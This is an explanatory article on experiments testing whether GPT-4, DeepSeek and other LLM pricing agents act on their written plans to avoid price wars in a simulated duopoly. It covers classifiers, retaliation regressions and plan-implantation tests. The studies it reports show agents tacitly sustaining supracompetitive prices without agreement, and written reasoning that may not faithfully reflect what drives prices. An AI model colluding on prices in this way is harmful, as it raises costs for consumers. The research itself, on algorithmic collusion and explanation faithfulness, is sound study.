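# Whether language-model pricing agents act on their stated plans to avoid price wars

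## What is a pricing agent's plan, and what would it mean to follow it?

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces the words that come next. A firm can use one as a pricing agent by describing recent sales to it each period, asking it for a price, and charging that price. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

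Economists and competition authorities are interested in pricing agents because two of them, working for rival firms, may keep prices high without any agreement between the firms. This could happen if each agent avoids cutting its price for fear of starting a price war, in which rivals respond to each other's cuts with more cuts and all lose profit. Some agents give this reason in their notes. One wrote, "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". It is hard to tell whether such a sentence affects the agent's next price, because the same model might have held its price without writing it.

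### Two firms, 300 periods

Researchers have studied this question most closely in the simulated market from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; revised August 2026). Two firms sell similar products, and an agent sets each firm's price. In each of 300 periods, both agents choose a price, a formula converts the two prices into sales, and each agent then sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents exchange no messages, so each can influence the other only through its prices. Their instructions are to maximize long-run profit, without specifying a method. The instructions don't mention retaliation or price wars, or that the rival is also a machine.

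The sales formula is a logit model, which divides customers among products according to how attractive each one is. A product at price p has the attraction

A(p) = exp((2 − p) / 0.25)

where 2 stands for the product's quality and 0.25 for how different the two products are in customers' eyes. A smaller second number would mean that customers switch more readily for a small saving. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × A(p₁) / (A(p₁) + A(p₂) + 1)

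units, and because each unit costs 1 to make, its profit is

π₁ = (p₁ − 1) × q₁

The 1 in the sales formula represents customers who buy neither product. Fish and colleagues included the 100 because they thought "80.4 units sold" would read more naturally to the model than 0.804. They also ran the market at three currency scales, multiplying costs and prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. They divide by that scale when they report prices, so the reported unit cost is always 1.

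Two prices serve as landmarks. At the Nash price, neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single period. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives it for this market. A firm that raises its price a little earns more on each unit and loses some customers, and the two effects balance when

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

where s is the firm's share of all potential customers. With both firms at the same price, the solution is about 1.473, and each firm then serves 47% of customers. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Such an owner loses nothing when a customer moves from one product to the other at the same price, only when the customer leaves the market, so a high price costs less in lost business. The condition becomes

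p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 2s)

and the solution is about 1.925, with 36% of customers at each firm. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive.

### What a price war costs

Suppose both firms charge 1.92, and one of them considers a cut. Against a rival at 1.92, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.66. The formulas above give these profits per period:

| Situation | Cutter's price | Rival's price | Cutter's profit | Rival's profit |
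|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| One firm cuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| The rival matches the cut | 1.66 | 1.66 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Both at the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The firm that cuts its price sells 62.1 units instead of 36.7, and its profit rises by about 7.2 per period until the rival responds. If the rival's response drives both prices down to the Nash level, the firm earns about 11.5 less per period than it did before the cut. One period of gain followed by one period of price war therefore leaves it about 4.2 worse off in total. If the rival only matches the cut to 1.66, the firm loses 4.5 per period, and two such periods cancel one period's gain.

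Whether a plan to avoid price cuts is a good one depends on how the rival reacts. If the rival never reacted, an agent that cut its price would collect 41 every period, and the plan would be a poor one. An agent that holds its price at 1.92 because it is concerned about retaliation never triggers that retaliation, so the price record is the same whether or not it has that concern. Fish and colleagues therefore examined the written plans, where such a concern might show.

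The agent cannot do this arithmetic, however, because it never sees the demand formula. It bases anything it writes about price wars on the unit cost, a record of past results and whatever it learned about pricing in training.

### What the agent reads and writes

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In period 50 it has no trace of period 49 beyond what the experimenters put in front of it. So in every period Fish and colleagues assemble a long text for each agent. It contains:

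- the goal, the unit cost and a ceiling above which no customer would buy;
- the market history, meaning both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods;
- two files that the model itself wrote one period earlier.

One file holds the agent's plan, or, in the words of the instructions, "what pricing strategies to test next". The other holds its insights, which are notes on what it has learned about the market. The instructions attribute both files to "a previous copy of yourself", so the plan is more like a note left for a colleague on the next shift than a resolution someone keeps in mind.

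The model replies by filling in a form, always in the same order: its observations, a new plan, new insights, and finally the price. The new plan and insights files overwrite the old ones.

A language model produces text from left to right, and each word can draw on everything before it. When the model sets the price, it can therefore draw on both the old plan, which it read at the start of the call, and the new plan, which it wrote a few lines before the price. Either plan could influence the price, and so could the observations. If an experimenter replaces the old plan, the model can still write any new plan before it sets the price.

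In one sample that Fish and colleagues print, the agent's first plan was to start slightly above cost, at "say $1.5", and its first price was exactly $1.50. In a sample from another run, the agent wrote in period 9 that it would continue to price slightly under its competitor, keeping a gap of $0.25 to $0.50. The competitor's latest price was $1.85, and the agent then charged $1.80, only five cents less. This broke the plan if the plan applied to period 9, but not if it applied only from period 10 on.

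Fish and colleagues tested the effect of the saved plans and insights by erasing them in a simpler market with only one firm, running GPT-4 twelve times under each condition. All 12 runs settled on the monopoly price when both files were intact, as did all 12 without the insights and 11 without the plans. With both files gone, only 6 did, using the market history and whatever the model wrote afresh. Some memory clearly helps, but losing the plans alone made almost no difference, presumably because the insights could carry much the same information. The model still wrote a new plan before setting each price in all four conditions, so the test concerns only the old plans. Since half the runs reached the monopoly price without any saved text, finding a sensible plan next to a sensible price is not enough to show that one produced the other.

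### The two instruction texts

The main experiment compares two versions of the opening instructions. Both make long-run profit the top priority and both tell the agent to explore different strategies. P1 then repeats the profit goal and concludes that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". P2 also invites "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data, and tells the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that nothing pays better. The texts therefore differ in several ways at once, and a difference in results cannot be pinned on the remark about lower prices alone. (The two sample runs described above used a third text, close to P2.)

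The remark about lower prices gives the model no new information. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents under each text whether a firm that undercuts a competitor typically sells more, and all 20 answers under each of P1 and P2 were yes. If the remark changes behaviour, it probably does so by making a familiar fact more prominent.

Fish and colleagues ran each text 21 times on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They chose it because it was the only one of five models they tried that reliably found the monopoly price when it had the market to itself. Both texts led to supracompetitive prices, and P1 led to clearly higher ones. Newer models have partly reproduced this pattern. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran P1 on GPT-5.2, then two months old, and prices averaged 1.79 over the last 50 periods, well above the Nash price. Garra used the same instructions and the same pair of files with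 DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again produced higher prices than P2, though lower ones than GPT-4 had set, and the P2 average fell below the Nash price.

Newer models also complicate the question of the two plans. GPT-4 could reason only on the form itself. GPT-5.2 reasons internally before it begins its answer, so it can choose a price before it writes the new plan. In that case, the plan would still appear above the price, even though the model had chosen the price first.

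### Three questions in one

"Does the agent follow its plan?" can mean at least three things, and an agent can pass on one and fail on another.

**Consistency** means only that the price matches the plan. Anyone can check this by comparing the two if the plan is specific enough, but many plans are not. Some plan sentences give a range, such as $4.85 to $4.95, so it is easy to check whether a price falls within it. Others apply only if the competitor's price drops below some level, and until then any price satisfies them. A fair number are about finding ways to cut production costs, which the agent cannot do. "Avoid a price war" is among the vaguer ones. If both firms have been charging 1.80, a next price of 1.80, 1.85 or probably even 1.78 would be compatible with it.

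An agent's price can easily be consistent with its plan even if the plan played no part in setting it. The philosopher Yamada points out in *Rule Following* that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, most of which have nothing to do with why the person acted. A price of 1.80 conforms to "avoid a price war", but also to "repeat the last price", "match the competitor" and "stay under 2".

A mismatch can still be informative, and researchers also look for mismatches outside pricing. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) introduces the term "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" for a difference between the plan an agent announces and what it then does. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examine programming agents that receive a plan. They argue that without checking whether an agent followed the plan, nobody can tell whether it solved a problem using the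 intended strategy or in some other way, such as by having seen the solution in its training data. Similarly, a high price does not by itself show that an agent was following a plan to keep prices high.

**Causal dependence** means that the price would have been different if the plan had been different and everything else the same. A price can match the plan without depending on it. Suppose both firms have charged 1.80 for forty periods, each earning about 32.7. The agent's saved plan is to hold at 1.80 to avoid a price war, and it charges 1.80. To test whether the price depended on the plan, we can erase the plan, leave the market history unchanged, and run the model again for that period. If it still charges 1.80 because it is continuing a long, profitable run of that price, the plan made no difference, even though someone who read the plan and then the price would have thought the agent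 was following it.

People can also do what they intended without carrying out the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because they forgot about it.

After the wipe, the model may look at the same history and write a new plan to hold at 1.80, and that plan may well shape the price. The experiment would then show that the old plan was dispensable, but not whether the new one was. Fish and colleagues also ran GPT-4 at a setting that makes its answers vary, so the same text can lead to 1.80 once and 1.83 the next time. A single rerun therefore proves little, and the experiment has to compare averages over many. Their implantation experiment does this by resetting thousands of periods and replacing the agent's plan with chosen sentences.

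An agent's price can depend on its plan and still contradict it. A plan to stay above the competitor's price might cause the model to lower its price, perhaps because the mention of a competitor triggers a tendency to undercut. The price might also depend on features of the text other than its meaning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how models explain themselves, notes that removing a comma from the input can change a model's output. For an agent to count as following its plan in any ordinary sense, changing the plan should move its price in the direction the new plan calls for.

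*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of **faithfulness**, in which an explanation is faithful to the degree that it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A plan to avoid a price war is very plausible, since a human pricing manager might write the same thing, but its plausibility is not evidence that it is faithful.

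A plan with a number and a reason might read "hold at 1.90, because a cut would start a price war." If replacing the number with 1.70 lowers the price to 1.70, but replacing the reason with a silly one, such as "customers like the look of 1.90," leaves the price at 1.90, then the price depends on the plan's number but not, on this occasion, on the concern about price wars. That concern could still have influenced the model in the earlier period, when it first chose 1.90 and wrote it down. Finding out would take a separate test of that period.

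A model's written account can also be accurate without affecting its price. The model might choose a price based on what it has learned about the rival's past reactions, and then accurately describe that reasoning. Deleting the description would not change the price.

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a similar problem about people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he held that a person can have many reasons for doing something but act on only one of them, and that only a causal account can explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Similarly, a pricing agent may have excellent reasons to avoid a price war but hold its price at 1.90 for a different reason.

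Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to test, and studies that use the word do not always measure it. Parcalabescu and Frank's *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests examine only a model's outputs. On that view, they show whether "the LLM keeps its story straight" but do not measure the internal computation that links the explanation to the answer. This seems accurate but a little too severe as a criticism, because it is still useful to know when a model's explanations are inconsistent.

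Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran nine language models in the same market, with agents that saw the latest prices and their cumulative profit and kept no saved plan. They tested whether the influences an agent claims in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, match the influences that show up statistically in its prices over time. They call this match structural faithfulness. For example, an agent that writes "my competitor's price affects mine" scores well if its prices track the competitor's. This check is stricter than comparing one plan with one price, because it covers a whole run and can expose a claimed influence that never appears in the data. But Lee and Park say explicitly that they do not test whether the written steps cause the price, so an agent could pass even if its written reasoning had no effect on its prices.

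## What do the agents write about price wars, and do their prices match?

Fish and colleagues looked for a link between plans and prices by counting how often the GPT-4 agents in their main experiment wrote about price wars, then checking whether the agents that did so more often also charged more. They split the plans into 88,419 sentences, counting each item of a bulleted list as its own sentence. P1 agents wrote 49.0% of the sentences and P2 agents wrote 51.0%.

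About one in 370 of these sentences (239 in total) contains the phrase "price war" or "pricing war". The 42 runs produced 25,200 plans, so fewer than one plan in a hundred mentions a price war. P1 agents wrote 59.8% of the 239 sentences, although they wrote slightly less than P2 agents overall.

### Sorting the sentences

An agent that mentions a price war may be planning to start one, so Fish and colleagues also needed to know what each sentence recommends. They used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The procedure has four steps:

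1. Convert each of the 239 sentences into a vector of 3,072 numbers, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.
2. Convert four sentences such as "We should avoid a price war" in the same way and average their vectors. Call the result A.
3. Do the same with four sentences such as "We should start a price war". Call the result S.
4. Measure how close each of the 239 vectors is to A and to S, using the cosine of the angle between them, and file the sentence under whichever is closer.

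The comparison amounts to a single score,

score = v · (A − S)

where v is the sentence's vector. A positive score means "avoid" and a negative score means "start".

By this method, 221 of the 239 sentences expressed a wish to avoid a price war, and 60.4% of those came from P1 agents. Adjusted for how much each group wrote, these sentences were about 1.6 times as common in P1 plans as in P2 plans.

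Fish and colleagues checked the classifier on 14 sentences, seven of each kind, and it sorted all of them correctly. However, eight of the 14 were the reference sentences that define A and S, so the test is weaker than the perfect score suggests. The "start" sentences averaged −0.06, closer to zero than the "avoid" sentences' average of 0.13, so a mildly aggressive sentence could be classified as "avoid". The classifier also has no category for sentences that fit neither label. For example, one P2 agent planned to hold its price at around $10 if a price war took its competitor below cost, which is not really a wish to start or avoid a price war. Still, P1's share is nearly the same before the sorting (59.8%) and after it (60.4%), so the difference between the two instruction texts hardly depends on the classifier.

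A bigger problem is that the sentences are not independent, because an agent can carry them over from its old plan to its new one. The samples printed by Fish and colleagues include two almost identical P2 sentences about occasional overpricing, from periods 87 and 88. An agent that repeated a warning about price wars for 30 periods would supply 30 of the 239 sentences, so the count is a poor measure of how many agents had the concern.

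### The other 88,180 sentences

To find out what else the agents planned, Fish and colleagues grouped all the sentences by meaning. They embedded each sentence as before and reduced each vector from 3,072 numbers to 20 using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the sentences differ most. This preserved about half of the total variation. The k-means algorithm grouped neighbouring vectors into 20 clusters, and GPT-4o labelled each cluster with a four-word summary of the ten sentences nearest its centre.

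The cluster that leans most towards P1 is about keeping the price within a range that has been profitable, and the one that leans most towards P2 is about undercutting the competitor. Both fit the prices, since P1 agents charged more than P2 agents (p < 0.00001). P1 agents also earned more (p < 0.05). But the cluster with the next strongest lean towards P1 is about reducing production costs, so a difference in what agents write does not necessarily lead to a difference in what they charge.

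Another cluster contains warnings against aggressive pricing. In some, the agents advise against deep cuts because they might set off a price war. In others, they object to the same cuts because they make the product look less valuable or because earlier cuts failed to raise profit. A search for the words "price war" can miss this second group, even though these agents also plan to avoid cuts that could cause one. Of the 20 sentences printed from this cluster, ten come from each instruction text, so P2 agents also seem to have been reluctant to cut deeply.

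Some P1 plans also call for undercutting. In the cluster about pricing slightly below the competitor, seven of the ten most typical sentences come from P1 agents. If both agents in a market followed this plan, they would keep undercutting each other and prices would fall. Something like this happens in one of the two sample runs described earlier, where the competitor's price falls in every period from $2.50 in period 4 to $1.80 in period 9. Yet prices in P1 runs typically ended well above the Nash price. Perhaps the two agents seldom held this plan at the same time, the minimum prices in many plans stopped the decline, or the agents didn't follow the plan.

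The counts can't distinguish these possibilities because they compare groups of runs and don't link each plan to the price that came next. Agents under P1 write more about avoiding price wars and also charge higher prices.

### Do agents retaliate when a rival cuts its price?

Fish and colleagues also looked for retaliation in the prices themselves. They estimated the equation

pₜ = a + γ × (own previous price) + δ × (rival's previous price) + error

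where a is a constant for each firm in each run, which removes lasting differences between expensive and cheap markets. γ measures how closely an agent sticks to its own last price, and δ measures how far it follows its rival. They used periods 101 to 300, in which every agent sees a full 100 periods of history, and had 2,100 observations for each instruction text.

γ was 0.484 for P1 and 0.280 for P2, and δ was 0.103 for P1 and 0.022 for P2. Fish and colleagues interpret the positive values as a reward-punishment scheme, in which an agent responds to low prices with low prices and to high prices with high ones, and conclude that P1 agents use a steeper scheme. So the agents that write more about avoiding price wars also seem to retaliate more when a rival cuts its price.

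Whether this breaks the plan depends on what the plan rules out. An agent that plans to avoid starting a price war must not cut first, but it can still respond to a rival that does. The P1 sentences that Fish and colleagues print mostly warn against cuts that could "initiate" or "spark" a price war, and they don't tell the agent to ignore its rival's cuts. In the standard economic theory of collusion, the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, because a firm has little reason to hold its price up unless it expects its rival to respond to a cut. On this view, an agent's readiness to retaliate gives its rival a good reason to plan to avoid price wars.

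The average response looks too weak to deter a price cut, though. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts to 1.66. With the P1 coefficients, the rival lowers its price by about 2.7 cents in the next period and, if the cut lasts, eventually by about 5 cents in total, to around 1.87. The firm that cut then earns about 39 per period, up from 33.7 before the cut. Its cut would stop raising its profit only if the rival came down to about 1.75. A firm that knew how its rival behaves on average, and cared only about profit, would therefore cut.

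These coefficients average over many small price movements, both up and down, so a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger response than they imply. The gap in δ between P1 and P2 is 0.081, with a standard error of about 0.048 if the two sets of runs are independent, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that P1 agents retaliate more is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they charge more.

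### DeepSeek agents write more and retaliate differently

Garra repeated both analyses on DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same number of runs. These agents wrote 1,610 sentences about price wars, nearly seven times as many as the GPT-4 agents. P1 agents wrote 53.4% of these sentences overall but 73.5% of the "avoid" sentences, while P2 agents wrote 69.7% of the "start" sentences.

These percentages imply roughly 860 "avoid" sentences and 750 "start" sentences, which is a nearly even split, whereas 92% of GPT-4's sentences were about avoidance. Some of this change may come from the classifier, since Garra used a different embedding model, E5-large-v2. Garra also warns that many "start" sentences only discuss an aggressive response or prepare for a price war, without recommending one. The clusters show a pattern similar to that of the sorted sentences. The cluster most strongly associated with P1 contains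 language about cooperation and stability, and it is almost nine times as common under P1 as under P2.

The instruction texts therefore affect what DeepSeek and GPT-4 agents write in much the same way, but their effect on retaliation is different. The last two columns of this table show the calculated fall in an agent's price when its rival makes a lasting cut of 10 cents.

| Study and model | Text | Own last price (γ) | Rival's last price (δ) | Fall in the next period | Eventual fall |
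|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 | P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 | 1.0 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 | P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.2 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 | P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.8 cents | 9.5 cents |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 | P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 | 1.7 cents | 9.6 cents |

In the period after a cut, DeepSeek agents respond about twice as strongly under P2 as under P1, which reverses the order for GPT-4. Here, the agents that write more about avoiding price wars are slower to retaliate, as one might naively expect from their plans. But they don't seem to be more forgiving in the long run. DeepSeek agents change their prices gradually, so the response builds up, and under both texts it eventually matches almost the whole cut. (The eventual figures are rough, because they are very sensitive to γ when γ is close to 1.)

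Whether P1 or P2 agents have the higher δ also depends on the choice of runs and periods. In the full data, the gap is again only about 1.7 standard errors. In the runs at the smallest currency scale, P2 agents responded clearly more strongly over periods 101 to 300 (a δ of 0.421 against 0.169), but P1 agents had the higher estimate over periods 2 to 150 (0.532 against 0.435). Neither study is a safe basis for general claims about price-war plans and retaliation.

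### Comparing different models

If writing about price wars generally accompanied high prices, models that write about them more should charge more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026; not the Lee of Lee and Park) lets us check this with four cheap, recent models. Each market had four firms, which gives a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents used a shortened version of P1, and their saved plans and insights were limited to 40 words each.

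| Model | Periods in which an agent's notes mention "price war" | Average final price when all four firms use the model | Chance of a price cut after a new undercut, periods 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 52.8% | 1.51 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.6% | 2.29 | 22% |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.4% | 2.62 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.9% | 1.91 | 18% |

DeepSeek agents mention price wars in more than half of all periods and end up with the lowest prices, while Claude agents hardly mention them and keep their prices fairly close to the monopoly level. This comparison is rough because the figures for notes and price cuts also include markets that mix different models. Still, it doesn't show that more talk about price wars goes with higher prices.

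DeepSeek agents may write about price wars because they are in one. When all four firms used DeepSeek, half of the runs settled near the Nash price after firms repeatedly undercut each other by one cent. Lee treats the agents' notes as a description of their pricing, not as evidence of what caused it.

The last column is also some evidence against the idea that retaliation keeps prices up. Claude and Gemini agents earned the highest profits when competing against agents of the same model, yet once prices had settled, they were the least likely to cut their prices after a rival undercut them. In the first 30 periods, however, both did so about half the time, so early retaliation could still have taught rivals not to undercut.

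### An instruction that changed the plans but not the prices

Fish and colleagues found the clearest mismatch between what the agents wrote and the prices they set when they gave GPT-4 a third instruction text, P3. P3 is the same as P2, except that the stated goal also says that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later.

In theory, this should make price cuts more attractive. In the earlier example, a cut to 1.66 gained the firm 7.2 at once and cost it 11.5 in the price war one period later. Such a cut is worthwhile only if the firm values next period's profit at less than about 63% of this period's. P3 doesn't specify how impatient the agent should be, so an agent could be mildly impatient and still leave its prices unchanged.

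Prices barely changed under P3. Over the last 50 periods of 12 runs, they averaged 1.685, against 1.689 under P2, and profits averaged 28.3, against 28.6. But a P3 plan was 1.8 times as likely as a P2 plan to express concern about price wars, and at least as likely as a P1 plan. P3 agents wrote 94 sentences about price wars, and the classifier put 91 of them under "avoid". P3 agents therefore wrote about price wars like P1 agents but priced like P2 agents. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play down its importance, led the model to think about it more.

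This result doesn't rule out that plans to avoid a price war affect the prices of the agents that write them. Such plans were still rare under P3, at roughly 1.3% of all plans, compared with 0.7% under P2. Even if each of the extra plans had raised an agent's price by 10 cents, the average price would have risen by less than a tenth of a cent, too little to detect in 12 runs.

The result is more of a problem for the idea that the number of such sentences measures a general inclination to avoid price wars, which affects the agent even when it writes nothing about them. Fish and colleagues suggest that P1 agents have such an inclination. If sentence counts measured it well, P3 agents should have priced more like P1 agents. However, P3 keeps P2's reminder that lower prices sell more, which could have cancelled out the inclination's effect.

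### Why the correlation cannot settle the question

In all of these comparisons, the plan and the price could share a cause, such as the instruction text, which the model reads every time it writes a plan and sets a price. P1's warning against undermining profitability could lead the model to write cautious plans and, separately, to set cautious prices. Plans and prices would then be correlated even if the plans had no effect on the prices.

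The market history could do the same, as in the earlier example of an agent that has seen forty profitable periods at 1.80. An agent whose rival keeps undercutting it has reason both to write about price wars and to lower its price, which would make price-war language more common where prices are low. Fish and colleagues found that the rival does affect an agent's prices. P1 agents charged less against P2 agents than against other P1 agents (p < 0.001), although their own instructions were the same.

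Counting more sentences or running more markets would not remove this problem, because the plans would still vary with the instructions and the history. To isolate a plan's effect, a researcher has to change only the plan, as implantation is meant to do.

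## Does changing the plan change the price?

In a simulated market, an experimenter can go back to any period, change one of the agent's files and run that period again. This is impossible with people. Fish and colleagues mention a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with lower cognitive skills favoured undercutting competitors and also charged lower prices. Their opinions about undercutting may have caused the low prices, but their cognitive skills may also have affected their prices directly. To find out, an experimenter would have to change only a manager's opinion.

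This is close to possible with a language model, and Fish and colleagues call their method implantation. They point out that language models are unreliable at describing their own strategies, which is a problem for the easier method of asking the model how it would react to various prices.

### How implantation works

The experiment has five steps:

1. Take three sentences from P1 plans that are as close as possible in meaning to "avoid a price war". Skip any that depend on a previous sentence, such as those that begin with "However".
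2. Pick one of the 42 runs of the main experiment, one of its two agents, and one of periods 2 to 13. Restore the market history exactly as it stood just before that period.
3. Replace the agent's whole plan with one of the three sentences, and erase its insights.
4. Run the model once and record the price it sets.
5. Compare this price with the one the agent originally set in the same period.

Doing this for every combination gives 3 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 3,024 new prices. Period 2 is the earliest starting point because the agent has no saved plan to replace in period 1.

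Two of the three sentences are almost the same. They advise against drastic price drops, which could cause a price war and reduce profits. The third mentions the risk of a price war and advises against constantly undercutting the competitor. None of them includes a price, so they make sense at any of the three currency scales. GPT-4 wrote all three while setting prices, so they are more realistic than sentences made up by the experimenters would be.

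Fish and colleagues erased the insights because they might contradict the new plan. In the sample run where the agent planned to stay $0.25 to $0.50 below its competitor, its insights described the same gap as ideal. If the experimenters had replaced only the plan, the agent would have read a warning about price wars followed by advice to keep undercutting.

### Prices move in the direction the text calls for

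Prices were 0.039 higher on average after implantation (p < 0.0001), for example about 1.84 instead of 1.80. In an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues introduced this experiment with the question "Does the LLM do what it says?" and presented the increase as evidence that it does.

They then repeated the experiment with four sentences about undercutting the competitor, two from P1 plans and two from P2 plans. These ranged from a proposal to test slight undercutting for a few rounds to a recommendation to undercut aggressively whenever the competitor's price drops. The 4,032 new prices were on average 0.038 lower than the originals (p < 0.0001).

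| Implanted text | Change in price, all runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Gap between the two texts | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Fish and colleagues describe each overall change as about 5% of the monopoly markup, meaning the monopoly price minus the unit cost. With the monopoly price of 1.925 used so far, it is closer to 4%. (Their figure fits the markup of a monopolist with only one product to sell, which is about 0.80.)

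Either way, the change is small compared with how much prices move in the early periods. In the nine-period sample run, the agent changed its price by 34 cents on average from one period to the next.

A small average increase could still come from a large effect on a few agents, though. A warning against drastic price drops should matter only when an agent is about to make one. If one agent in ten was about to cut its price by 40 cents and the warning stopped it, the average price would rise by 4 cents. The average would rise by the same amount if every agent added 4 cents to its price, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Only in the first case would the agents be following the warning, which is against deep cuts and doesn't recommend raising prices.

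### Why the two experiments are stronger together

The avoidance experiment alone cannot show that the new sentence raised the price, because implantation also removes the agent's old plan and erases its insights, and either change could have had the same effect. For example, agents might charge more when they lose their notes. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The undercutting experiment helps because it makes the same deletions in the same periods of the same runs. Let E be the effect of everything the two experiments share, including the deletions. Let A be the effect of the avoidance text and U the effect of the undercutting text. Assuming that these effects add up, the results are

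E + A = 0.039

E + U = −0.038

Subtracting the second line from the first removes E and leaves

A − U = 0.077

So the price depends on the content of the implanted text, since an agent that ignored its saved plan would have set the same average price in both experiments. This is the best evidence so far of causal dependence, as defined earlier, and the prices also differ in the expected direction.

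But the two equations have three unknowns, so they don't determine A. If the deletions have no effect, the avoidance text raises prices by 0.039 and the undercutting text lowers them by 0.038. If the deletions raise prices by 0.039, the avoidance text has no effect and the undercutting text lowers prices by 0.077. If the deletions raise prices by 0.05, the avoidance text lowers them slightly. To find E, someone would have to implant a sentence unrelated to raising or lowering prices. Fish and colleagues report no such test alongside either experiment.

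### What happens when agents lose their notes

In the single-firm experiment described earlier, only 6 of 12 runs reached the monopoly price when Fish and colleagues erased both saved files after every period, compared with all 12 when they left both intact. This gives some reason to think that deletions matter.

The drop from 12 to 6 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.014 on Fisher's exact test). We can learn very little from the drop from 12 to 11 when only the plans were removed. If losing the plans had reduced the true success rate to 75%, we would still see 11 or more successes in about one in six experiments. So these runs show that the agent can usually succeed without the plans when the insights are intact, but they don't show that the plans are useless in that case.

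An agent with an implanted plan is somewhere between "no insights" and "no memory". It still has a plan, but the plan is a single general sentence. The original plans averaged three or four sentences, and many included a price range that had worked well. Without that detail, the agent has to rely on the market history, which covers at most 12 periods at this stage, and this could easily affect its price.

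However, we can't tell in which direction. A run counted as a success if nearly all prices in periods 201 to 300 were within 5% of the monopoly price, so the number of failures doesn't show whether prices in the other runs were too high, too low or unstable. These runs also had only one firm, which can't get into a price war without a rival, so they provide no evidence about plans to avoid one.

The model also wrote new plans in every condition, so plans it wrote and used within a single period may have contributed to the six successful runs without memory.

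### Are P1 agents already inclined to avoid price wars?

The avoidance sentences raised P2 prices almost three times as much as P1 prices (p < 0.001 for the difference). The undercutting sentences lowered P1 prices twice as much as P2 prices (p < 0.05). Fish and colleagues attribute this to P1's "predisposition" to avoid price wars. If P1 agents already take price wars into account, telling them to do so should change little. Similarly, P2 agents may already be inclined to undercut, so a plan to undercut has less effect on them.

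For P1 agents, prices were 0.070 higher after the implanted avoidance text than after the implanted undercutting text. Their original prices were 0.050 above the lower of these two levels, or 71% of the way to the higher one. For P2 agents, the gap was 0.083 and the original prices were 30% of the way up. So P1 agents originally priced more like agents with a plan to avoid price wars, and P2 agents more like agents with a plan to undercut.

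The two scales are about the same length, which suggests that agents respond about equally to a plan's content under both instruction texts.

This result fits a predisposition, but it doesn't show that the predisposition is about price wars. The result could also come from what the agents had written in the files that the experimenters deleted. P1 prices fell relative to P2 prices with both implanted texts, by 0.038 with the avoidance text and by 0.025 with the undercutting text. We would expect this if the P1 agents' own notes had been keeping their prices up.

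Those notes rarely mentioned price wars. More often, they recommended staying within a profitable range, such as $2.24 to $2.27. A plan like that keeps an agent from cutting its price whether or not the agent takes retaliation into account. If this explanation is right, the saved plans do affect prices, but mostly through ordinary advice about what to charge.

### Following a plan or obeying a note

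The implanted sentences are written as instructions, which developers train language models to follow. An agent that reads "avoid drastic price drops" may comply for the same reason it follows the instructions at the start of its prompt. P1 and P2 differ by a few lines of those instructions, and they lead to different prices. On this view, implantation shows only that GPT-4 reacts to text about pricing, wherever it appears.

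This objection is partly right. But an agent's own plan also reaches it as a note in a file, and is usually also written as an order. If GPT-4 follows notes in this file, its own plans would presumably affect its prices in the same way.

The more serious problem is that the agent usually bases its plan on the market history it is about to read again. If the plan is removed, the agent may get the same idea from the history, as in the earlier example of a long stretch at 1.80. A plan to undercut, taken from a different run, gives the agent an idea it might not have had. A plan from another run could therefore change the price even if the agent's own plan made no difference.

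The bias could also go the other way. An agent's own plan could have a much stronger effect than any of the implanted sentences if it is more specific. "Avoid drastic price drops" allows almost any price, while "stay between $2.24 and $2.27" allows only four. An average change of 4 cents is therefore not a good estimate of the effect of GPT-4's plans in general.

It is also unclear whether the concern about price wars is what raises the price. Each avoidance sentence contains advice about price cuts and a reason for it. The advice alone might have had the same effect, just as an agent might follow a plan to "hold at 1.90" whatever reason came after it. Comparing these sentences with the undercutting sentences can't separate the two effects, because both the advice and the reasons differ. Fish and colleagues' conclusion that their agents keep prices high partly because of "price-war concerns"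 therefore goes further than this evidence supports.

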